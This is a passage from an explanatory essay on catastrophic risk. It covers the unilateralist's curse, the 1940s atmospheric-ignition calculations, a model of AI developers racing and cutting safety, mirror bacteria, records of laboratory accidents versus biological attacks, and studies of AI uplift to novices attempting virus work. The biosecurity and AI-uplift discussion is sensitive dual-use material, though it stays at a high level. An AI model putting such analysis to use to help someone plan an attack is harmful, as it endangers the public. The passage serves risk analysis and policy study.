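| −3 | 0.13% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 13% |

When the project's true value is −1, a lone decision-maker would usually get it right, but at least one of ten would probably start the project, even though most of the ten opposed it. The average of the ten estimates is much more reliable than a single one, but the person with the highest estimate decides for everybody, and that estimate is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. Auctions have a similar problem, the "winner's curse". *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, judging by what everyone else thought the item was worth.

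The table also shows that the curse weakens quickly as a project gets worse compared with the size of people's errors. Destroying the world is about as bad as anything could be, so nobody would start a project if they could see it would do that. The curse matters more when a project has real benefits and people disagree about its small chance of catastrophe.

Suppose such a project would bring a benefit of 1 if it went well and a loss of 1,000 if it went badly. It is then worth doing only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.1%. Suppose the chance is really 1%, and people's estimates of it are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Someone who underestimates it tenfold will think the project just about worthwhile. If that is an error of one standard deviation, the figures in the top row apply again. One person would start the project 16% of the time, for an overall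 risk of catastrophe of 0.16%. With ten people, someone would start it 82% of the time, and the risk would be about 0.8%.

Bostrom and colleagues give a real example of a unilateral mistake. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

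People can avoid the curse by deciding together. A project with a true value of −1 has about a 3% chance of going ahead if five people decide by majority vote, compared with 58% if any one of them can go ahead alone. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

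A careful person can also correct for the curse without consulting anyone, by considering what it would mean if nobody else wanted to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which good and bad projects are equally common. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead whenever they estimate the project's value to be positive. If four people can act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is at least 1. The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people often mistake the curse for a flaw in all collective action, when agents who reason this way can largely escape it. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideal reasoners could escape it, but doubt that people usually can.

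They admit that the world might well have been worse off if people had always deferred to their peers, because so much progress came from dissidents. One example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same access would probably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes this admission. But humanity survived all its past mistakes, so the good record of dissidents is weak evidence about projects that might kill everyone.

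### Setting fire to the air

Unlike Thomas Austin, who didn't think he was risking anything important, some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb considered whether they might be putting the world at risk.

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon dismissed the idea, but Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's work in Chicago, took it more seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as calling this outcome "the ultimate catastrophe". He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

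Physicists worked on the question during the war, but the best-known written calculation dates from August 1946, a year after the first test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to a mass of hot air with the rate at which the air would lose energy as radiation. A fire can spread only if it gains energy faster than it loses it. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose the value that made the danger look greater. For example, they assumed that every collision that could cause fusion did so, and that it released as much energy as any such reaction could.

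Even so, the losses were always larger than the gains. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures far higher than any planned bomb could produce. Counting the energy that fast electrons pass to light would have widened it. The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they wrote that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment, which made further work "highly desirable".

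Later work was more reassuring. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about twenty times its actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The largest bomb ever tested had a yield of about 50 megatons.

The claim that the scientists accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton and published her account in 1959. She wrote that the project would have stopped if the chance had been higher than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. When another writer repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability because ignition was impossible. In a 1991 interview that undefined314 quotes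 on the website Physics Forums, he called ignition "incredibly impossible".

Bethe was in a better position to know, since he had worked on the physics. The 1946 report supports him to some extent, because it gives no probability. If the physics is right, the air either loses energy faster than it gains it or doesn't, so a one-in-a-million chance would not refer to anything. Buck's account is also hard to reconcile with Compton's remark about the Nazis, which suggests that Compton would have accepted no chance at all.

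The figure is still worth considering as a rule for taking risks, though, even if nobody used it that way. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. The Second World War killed more people than that on an average day. Somebody who counted only the living could therefore have accepted the risk to end the war one day sooner. If they also counted a thousand times as many people in future generations, the expected loss would rise to about seven million. Either way, they would resemble the man who presses the button for a prize after working out the odds. He wants the world to continue, and whether he is reckless depends on whether the prize justifies the risk.

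A very low calculated risk also leaves out the chance that the calculation is wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010. The total risk is the average of the risk if the calculation is sound and the risk if it is flawed, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious error, and in that case the risk is 1%. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, almost all of it from the possible error.

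Bomb designers did make such an error in the Castle Bravo test of 1954, as Yudkowsky points out. They expected a yield of four to eight megatons but got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. The fallout killed at least one person. This doesn't mean the atmospheric calculation was unreliable, since the physicists who did it deliberately exaggerated the danger and still found a margin of safety. But Castle Bravo suggests that bomb designers' error rate was higher than one in 1,000.

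### Cutting safety to win

The wartime physicists also thought they were racing Germany to the bomb. In a race, otherwise careful people may take risks because they expect a rival to take them. Stopping the race is difficult because an agreement to slow down often needs everyone's cooperation, so any one party can spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when a plan has this weakness.

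In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled how a race affects safety. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, though they say the model could apply to other technologies. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, and a disaster at 0.

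In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams choose the same *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
- It might have won anyway, and a disaster is now more likely if it does. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

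The teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore

1 − *μ*/(*en*)

if *en* is greater than *μ*, and zero otherwise. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams produce an 80% chance. If enmity falls to one half, these figures become zero and 60%.

A higher *μ* makes the race safer, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners. More surprisingly, information usually makes it more dangerous. With *μ* equal to 2 and *e* equal to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

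| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A leading team that can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions, while one that knows it is far ahead is freer to be careful. But adding teams makes the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

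Armstrong and colleagues don't offer these percentages as forecasts. They assume that every team knows exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, which no real developer does. A real team might also be overconfident about its safety, which would make the outcome worse than in the model.

The parameter *e* matters most for the dependence argument. A team with *e* equal to 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, so the only world it needs is one in which it has won. With two teams and *μ* equal to 1, the risk is zero when *e* is one half or less. So needing the world can be enough to prevent a disaster, if the competitors don't mind too much which of them runs it.

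Some writers call a danger like this a structural risk. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced the idea to debates about AI in a 2019 essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They argued that people who sort every harm into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm, such as a system that failed or a person who abused it. The causes may go back further, to the incentives everybody faced. In the racing model, no team wants a disaster, so a disaster wouldn't be misuse. Calling it an accident would also be misleading, because every team knows the odds and chooses its precautions accordingly. Replacing one reckless team with a careful one would not help much, since the careful team would probably lose to another reckless one. A remedy would have to change the race, for example by merging teams or building trust between them.

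But the disaster at the end of the race would still be a machine doing something its makers didn't want. A structural risk is therefore better understood as something that raises the chance of accidents or misuse, rather than as a separate kind of event. For Yudkowsky's question, it belongs with recklessness, because the people responsible knowingly risked an outcome that none of them wanted.

### People who stopped

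In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky was making plans to build a powerful AI. He recalls in his chapter on biases that he expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology, and that it gave him "not the least anxiety". He attributes this to a bias described in the chapter, in which people who know little about a technology and expect great benefits from it tend to assume that its risks are small.

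*The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an online essay by Yudkowsky (2008), describes how he looked back in late 2002 at his 1997 proposals and realized that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have been deadly. He had argued that the wisest course was to go ahead at full speed, and had claimed to have allowed for the risk of a fundamental mistake, but he had never really felt that the mistake could happen. He stopped, and began telling people that he was not ready to write code. This was hard because he lost status among AI researchers, who respected people with a program or a company.

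Yudkowsky admits that he wasn't about to run any code, and he thinks it would be vain to claim that he almost destroyed the world. The essay doesn't show that his plans would have produced any working AI. His account still usefully describes how a person with good intentions can miss a danger for years, though it comes only from him and he tells it to make a point.

Readers raised the problem of competition almost at once. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in the comments that making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on doing the safety work first was unlikely to be first. Yudkowsky had tried to answer this in the essay itself. He thought that researchers could vividly imagine a rival beating them but not their own project killing everyone, so they feared the wrong thing. That may be true of many researchers,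 but it doesn't answer Legg, because a rival could build the dangerous system regardless of what other researchers feared.

More people took part in the decision to stop work towards mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things have a left- or right-handed form, as gloves do. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness to those in ordinary life. Nobody has made one, but some biologists had been working towards it because they were curious about how life works and because mirror-image molecules might make longer-lasting medicines.

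In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread around the world with little to stop them. They thought making one was probably at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for it. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell herself but stopped after studying the risks.

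These scientists had ordinary goals, and they gave up their work once they saw that it might destroy the world, as the dependence argument predicts. But they were lucky that few laboratories could do the work, no product was close to market, and nobody would lose a race by waiting. In the racing model's terms, *n* and *e* were both low. Some of them had also pursued the idea for years before anyone examined the danger closely.

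Other scientists have since discussed which research to restrict, including at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Most of the disagreement is about research that stops short of a living cell, such as work on mirror-image proteins, which can't reproduce and could be medically useful. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. But in January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in its annual Doomsday Clock statement, complained that there was still no international plan for dealing with the risk. Without one, a laboratory that thought the danger was exaggerated could create mirror cells on its own.

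## Laboratory accidents and biological attacks compared

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but scientists have worked with ordinary dangerous microbes for well over a century, and a few people have used them as weapons. Comparing the resulting accidents and attacks is one of the few ways to check Yudkowsky's ranking against real events.

### Seventy-one events

Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, list 71 events that exposed, or could have exposed, people or animals to a highly dangerous microbe. They started from earlier lists, government reports, books and newspaper articles, and followed up the sources in each. They included only events involving microbes that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards, and left out infections that health workers caught from patients.

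Six of the 71 entries are deliberate acts. Two are alleged attacks by governments in southern Africa, two are alleged tests of weapons on people in Iraq and North Korea, and two are terrorist attacks. The other 65 are accidents and lapses, such as needle injuries, mislabelled samples and missing mice. The death tolls below are totals for the entries, excluding an influenza epidemic that began in 1977.

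| | Accidents and lapses | Deliberate acts |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 65 | 6 |
| Known or alleged deaths | roughly 75 to 110 | at least 87 |
| Deadliest event | Sverdlovsk, 1979: 66 to over 100 | Rhodesia, late 1970s: at least 82 |

Accidents outnumber deliberate acts by about eleven to one, but the two groups killed similar numbers of people. One event accounts for nearly all the deaths in each group. Among the deliberate acts, that event is an anthrax outbreak that infected thousands of people during Rhodesia's civil war. Manheim and Lewis think recent analyses strongly imply that the outbreak wasn't natural, though this is disputed. The other deliberate acts killed five people in total.

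In April 1979 a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax after a misunderstanding during maintenance. At least 66 people died, and Manheim and Lewis put the toll at more than 100. The plant belonged to a secret weapons programme that violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had joined. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president acknowledged a military cause only in 1992. Although the leak was an accident, the anthrax was there because the state wanted to be able to kill people elsewhere.

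The 1977 influenza infected millions of people and killed about 700,000, according to one commonly quoted but very rough estimate. The virus closely matched a strain from around 1950. Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, so this one had probably been frozen for most of the time in between. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human action brought it back, but nobody has established how. The possible explanations they mention are an escape from weapons research or similar work, a vaccine trial that used live virus, and a deliberate release. The virologist Peter Palese wrote in 2004 that a Chinese colleague attributed the virus's return to vaccine trials on several thousand military recruits, though Palese acknowledged that there was no hard evidence.

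Deliberate release seems the least likely explanation, because many people over 20 already had some immunity, making the virus an odd choice of weapon. If the vaccine theory is right, people trying to prevent influenza accidentally started a worldwide epidemic.

### Missing accidents

The list of accidents is certainly incomplete. A worker who reports an accident may be blamed for it, and the laboratory may lose its funding. Manheim and Lewis note that a review of the medical literature had found only three of their 71 events. They know about many of the American events because a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, requested university records for 2003 to 2006.

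Confidential sources show far more laboratory infections than public reports do. An anonymous survey in Belgium found between 74 and 95 infections that had never become public, compared with three that had. Medical records from the American biological weapons programme, which ended in 1969, show 423 infections over 27 years, most of which the public learned about decades later.

Canada now requires laboratories to report incidents. In *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) counted 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures. That is about 52 exposures a year in one country, but the Canadian rules also cover much milder microbes than those on Manheim and Lewis's list. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* reports that only three exposures that year led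 to confirmed infections, and none involved the most dangerous group of microbes.

A single infection can put many other people at risk. When an American researcher died of plague in 2009, 30 laboratory colleagues and 62 other contacts received preventive treatment, according to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*.

### Three attackers and their aims

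In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had founded a commune in Oregon, contaminated food in local restaurants with salmonella. They hoped to keep voters at home so that their candidates would win a county election. The attack made 751 people ill and put 45 in hospital, but nobody died. Health officials first blamed careless food handlers, and the truth came out about a year later, after the guru fell out with his aides. Other attacks may still be recorded as ordinary outbreaks.

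Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to set off an apocalyptic war, wanted far more deaths. It tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s but killed nobody. Manheim and Lewis observe that Aum had more money and resources than nearly any other terrorist group, and that the authorities were making almost no effort to stop it. Specialists have suggested several technical reasons for the failure. The public learned of these attempts only because Aum later attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon, which led to a full investigation.

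In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and two senators. Twenty-two people caught the disease and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from, and some of his colleagues never believed he did it.

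The FBI suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on. Someone with that motive would need the world to survive and the American government to keep funding research.

Only Aum wanted deaths on a vast scale, roughly as the dependence argument predicts. In a joint article, Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker observe that governments and terrorists with specific aims are reluctant to release biological weapons because nobody can predict how far they will spread (Rees, 2021). Rees and Pinker worry more about a lone person who doesn't care who becomes infected.

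But the rarity of such attacks has two possible explanations. Pinker argues that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge and discipline to carry it out. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity mostly to the limits of technology, and argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available.

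Making technology easier to use could add a great deal of danger if attacks are rare mainly because people lack the means, but would add little if they are rare mainly because few people have the motive. Past attacks don't show which explanation is right, because hardly anyone has had the means. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge that the few groups that wanted to destroy humanity had ambitions far beyond their capability. This suggests that a lack of capability stopped those groups, but it doesn't show how many other people would join them if it became easier.

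### From intention to attack

Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* models capability by treating an attack as a chain of *N* independent steps between an actor's intention and a biological event. The attack fails if the actor fails at any step.

An actor's chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve as its power increases. Very weak actors almost always fail, very powerful ones almost always succeed, and the chance rises steeply in between. A powerful actor such as a state is the more likely culprit when an attack takes many steps, but when it takes few, the culprit can be more likely to be a weak actor because there are more of them.

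When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one matters most. Suppose a weak actor has a 90% chance at each of nine steps and a 1% chance at the tenth. The chance of completing all ten is about 0.4%. Making one of the easy steps certain would hardly change that, but if somebody else completed the hard step, the chance would rise a hundredfold, to 39%. Sandberg and Nelson therefore recommend making sure that steps are difficult enough and hard to bypass.

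Aum had plenty of money but still failed at some step in the chain. If the FBI was right about Ivins, he had no organization behind his attack, but his employer had already given him the training and material that Aum lacked. Such a person, the "disgruntled postdoc" of the paper's full title, is weak in most respects but has few steps left to complete.

The model leaves out repeated attempts and accidents, which could change the result. An actor who fails can try again, as Aum did. With a 1% chance of success on each attempt, ten independent attempts would give a nearly 10% chance of at least one success. An actor can also cause a disaster by accident before completing the chain. A leak from the Soviet biological weapons programme killed people in Sverdlovsk, though nobody had decided to use a weapon. So a powerful state may be the most likely source of some accidents as well as of a large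 attack.

In an article with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Nelson has since argued that a focus on "lone wolf" attackers has left threats from states and terrorist groups under-examined. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes the article.

### Defences that create new risks

After the anthrax letters, the American government spent billions of dollars on research into vaccines, treatments and ways of detecting an attack. This work needed more high-containment laboratories, which have special equipment and procedures to keep dangerous microbes inside. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest safety level had risen from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. It also found that no agency was responsible for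 assessing their combined risk.

If Ivins sent the letters, the attack came from inside the biodefence programme, and the government responded by training more people for biodefence work. Manheim and Lewis suggest that a large biodefence effort "may pose a greater bioterrorist threat than the one it is trying to combat". They note that the only recorded deaths from bioterrorism came from a microbe grown by a researcher in a state programme, while outside groups had repeatedly failed. They would consider training and employing fewer people for this work.

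There is also a reasonable case for the expansion. The same research can help against natural outbreaks, which are a constant threat, and after 2001 the government tightened its checks on people with access to dangerous microbes. Manheim and Lewis themselves call basic research demonstrably valuable. Whether the expansion is worth the risk depends largely on how likely an outside attack is, which nobody knows.

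Manheim and Lewis list ten accidents and lapses from 1975 to 2001 and 55 from 2002 to 2016, a tenfold rise in the yearly rate. They think the small number of early cases probably reflects poor records rather than fewer accidents. More than half of the later cases, 28, date from the four years that the Sunshine Project's requests covered. After 2006 the rate fell to 2.4 a year, still over six times the rate before 2002.

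Manheim and Lewis think it plausible that the expansion also caused some accidents, because there was more work and laboratories may have neglected safety in the rush. But they suspect that the number of real exposures later held steady or fell, even as laboratories reported more minor incidents. Federal reports continued to show one or two infections a year.

With 3.3 times as many laboratories, the risk per laboratory would have to fall by about 70% to keep the total risk the same. Better training might achieve this for needle injuries. Accidents that could start an epidemic are so rare that it is much harder to know whether their risk has fallen by that much.

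The dispute is sharpest over "gain-of-function" experiments, some of which make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say the experiments help scientists prepare for natural mutations. Critics answer that the virus might escape or somebody might steal it. The American government stopped funding some of this research in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017, and President Trump ordered new restrictions in May 2025.

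### Small disasters and very large ones

No accident or attack on the list killed ten million people, but this record is good evidence only against a risk much above 7% a year. At a yearly risk of 7%, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through the 42 years from 1975 to 2016 without a disaster that large. A 7% yearly risk would make such a disaster almost certain within a century. A yearly risk of 0.01%, or about 1% a century, also fits the record.

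How much rarer events become as they get deadlier also matters. If each tenfold rise in the number of deaths made an event three times rarer, events that kill around 10,000 people would cause more than three times as many deaths in the long run as events that kill around 1,000, and the largest disasters would cause most of the deaths. If each tenfold rise made an event 30 times rarer, small events would cause most of the deaths. Most of the 71 events killed nobody, so they provide little evidence about which pattern holds for disasters far larger than any so far.

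An accident that harmed nobody may have come close to being very serious. In 2004 and 2005 a company sent kits to thousands of laboratories to test how well they could identify influenza. Instead of a harmless strain, the kits contained the virus from the 1957 pandemic, to which most people under 50 probably had no immunity. Nobody caught it, so it appears in the list as one entry with no infections, much like the entries for missing mice.

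The ratio of accidents to attacks might also change as disasters get larger. Needle injuries are very common and almost always harm only one person. Someone who wanted to kill everybody would look for a weapon that could harm many more, although so far such people have lacked the ability to make one. An accident could do comparable harm only if a laboratory already had a microbe capable of it. Accidents outnumber attacks eleven to one on the list, but that ratio can't be extended to an event thousands of times worse than anything listed.

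### The bet on "bioterror or bioerror"

Rees and Pinker have bet on whether a much larger disaster would happen. In 2002 Rees first wrote about the danger and predicted on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. They could include people who needed hospital treatment, so the bet was about a disaster far smaller than extinction. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with $400 at stake for charity.

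Pinker argued that the odds are against any specific, extreme kind of event that has never happened. He also thought that pessimists win undeserved respect for seeming responsible. Rees replied that one sudden loss can erase many years of steady gains, and that rare extreme events account for most of the risk. Their bet covered terror and error together, so no outcome could have shown by itself which was more likely.

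COVID-19 easily passed the bet's threshold of a million casualties, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if the virus had come from a laboratory. In January 2021 most experts believed that it had spread to people from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men put off settling the bet because, as Rees explains, neither thought that a laboratory leak could be dismissed.

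Rees and Pinker later adopted a rule for their bet from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees would win if two of 11 health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Metaculus resolved the question as "No", so Pinker won under that rule.

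The result is better evidence about the agencies than about the virus. Ridley, who favours the laboratory theory, had predicted it because most of the agencies had taken no position and he did not expect them to take one. Pinker told him that he would put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) agreed that winning the bet did not resolve the scientific question.

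Official bodies still disagree about COVID's origin. Scientific American's *Lab-Leak Intelligence Reports Aren’t Scientific Conclusions* describes an earlier stage, when the FBI and the Department of Energy supported a laboratory origin but most American intelligence agencies favoured a natural one or took no side. In January 2025, weeks after the bet's deadline, the CIA also came to favour a laboratory origin. Klepper (2025), in *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, reported that the agency had low confidence in its finding. The change came from a review of existing information, not new intelligence, according to ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025).

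The World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of Covid-19 reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not supplied the information needed to investigate one. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 446* that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, leaned towards a natural origin about as strongly as they had two years before.

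The comparison between accidents and attacks depends heavily on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The disease has caused more than seven million confirmed deaths, so if it did, that one accident killed far more people than everything on Manheim and Lewis's list. American intelligence agencies agreed in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, and the serious argument since then has been about whether the pandemic began naturally or by accident.

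## Deliberate misuse of AI

The strongest case for expecting deliberate destruction is that AI could give people who want mass deaths the skills of a trained microbiologist. Aum Shinrikyo wanted deaths on a vast scale but never got its biological weapons to work. Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, had the necessary skill, but if the FBI was right, he wanted to save a vaccine programme.

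### Motive and skill

Dario Amodei sets out this case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he is warning about a product he sells. He argues that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague. Someone who could release one probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. This is the dependence argument applied to scientists. Amodei fears that a powerful AI could guide the loner through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps somebody fix a computer.

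Amodei builds on a warning from the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), who wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could make humans an endangered species. Because these technologies would not require large facilities or rare materials, Joy feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". He wanted people to give up whole areas of research, a position Amodei considers too pessimistic.

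Joy worried about both "accidents and abuses", while Amodei uses the passage to discuss abuses. But an AI that helps a malicious novice do advanced biology could also enable a well-meaning novice to make a serious mistake. By the formula for many actors, new users make deliberate destruction more likely relative to accidents only if they raise the average rate of malicious acts by a larger factor than they raise the average rate of mistakes.

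Amodei's argument has three premises: lack of skill has stopped most would-be mass murderers, skilled people are less likely than others to want mass murder, and dangerous help will get past AI companies' safeguards. A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the second premise. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, 10,000 of whom have the skill to kill on a vast scale. One in a million skilled people wants to, compared with one in 100,000 among everyone else. The expected number of people with both skill and motive is 0.01. If AI gave everyone the skill, the number would be about 1,000, which is 100,000 times as many. The difference in motive accounts for only a factor of ten in that increase, and the spread of skill accounts for the remaining factor of 10,000.

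The argument could therefore hold even if skilled people were the more dangerous group, as Righetti (2025) assumes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He estimates how many people in each group would try to make a virus as a weapon in a given year: 0.3 per million biologists with laboratory doctorates, 0.03 per million people with a bachelor's degree in science or technology, and 0.01 per million others. Biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible, and their better chance of success makes it more tempting to try. If skilled people in the invented country were 30 times as likely as others to have the motive, instead of a tenth as likely, giving everyone the skill would still raise the expected number from 0.01 to about 3.3.

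Amodei and Righetti disagree less than these figures suggest, because Righetti is estimating attempts. Someone who wants to kill millions but knows he could never make a virus doesn't try, so Righetti's estimate doesn't include him. If AI made the work easier, he might try. Amodei makes a similar point about the finding that many terrorists are fairly well educated. He says that when an attack is difficult, the people who succeed will be skilled, whatever unskilled people would like to do.

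Some evidence supports the first premise. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, says in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that lack of expertise was a major reason past attempts to make biological weapons failed. Aum is a partial exception because its chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University and still failed. Amodei mistakenly calls Endo the group's leader.

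But people may also lack the motive, as Pinker argued about past attacks. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who co-wrote the list of 71 laboratory events, gives the same explanation for why terrorism is rare. He says most people don't want to do it because they're "busy."

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that people who could use AI to start an epidemic may not want to. An epidemic might infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent men. Even with AI's help, starting one would take months of careful work, which might take more patience than most disturbed people have. Amodei would bet against an immediate attack once one became widely possible.

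He still considers this "very flimsy protection". Some terrorists are patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and methods of murder go in and out of fashion. Serial killers were common in America in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology explains the change. A motive that is rare now could spread the same way.

### What the trials found

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do harm that comes from using an AI system. Test scores measure it indirectly. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a beginner using the model may not know what to ask, or may fail to notice a bad answer.

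Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%.

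*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 report on a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, counts AI as giving real uplift only when it makes an inexperienced person competent at practical laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of practical work so far, a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to work on five tasks that imitate parts of the process of making a virus. The tasks used a virus that is not known to cause disease. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet.

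Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is so wide because very few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

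Other measures from the trial are more favourable to AI. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full analysis. A larger share of that group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate from all the tasks combined that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

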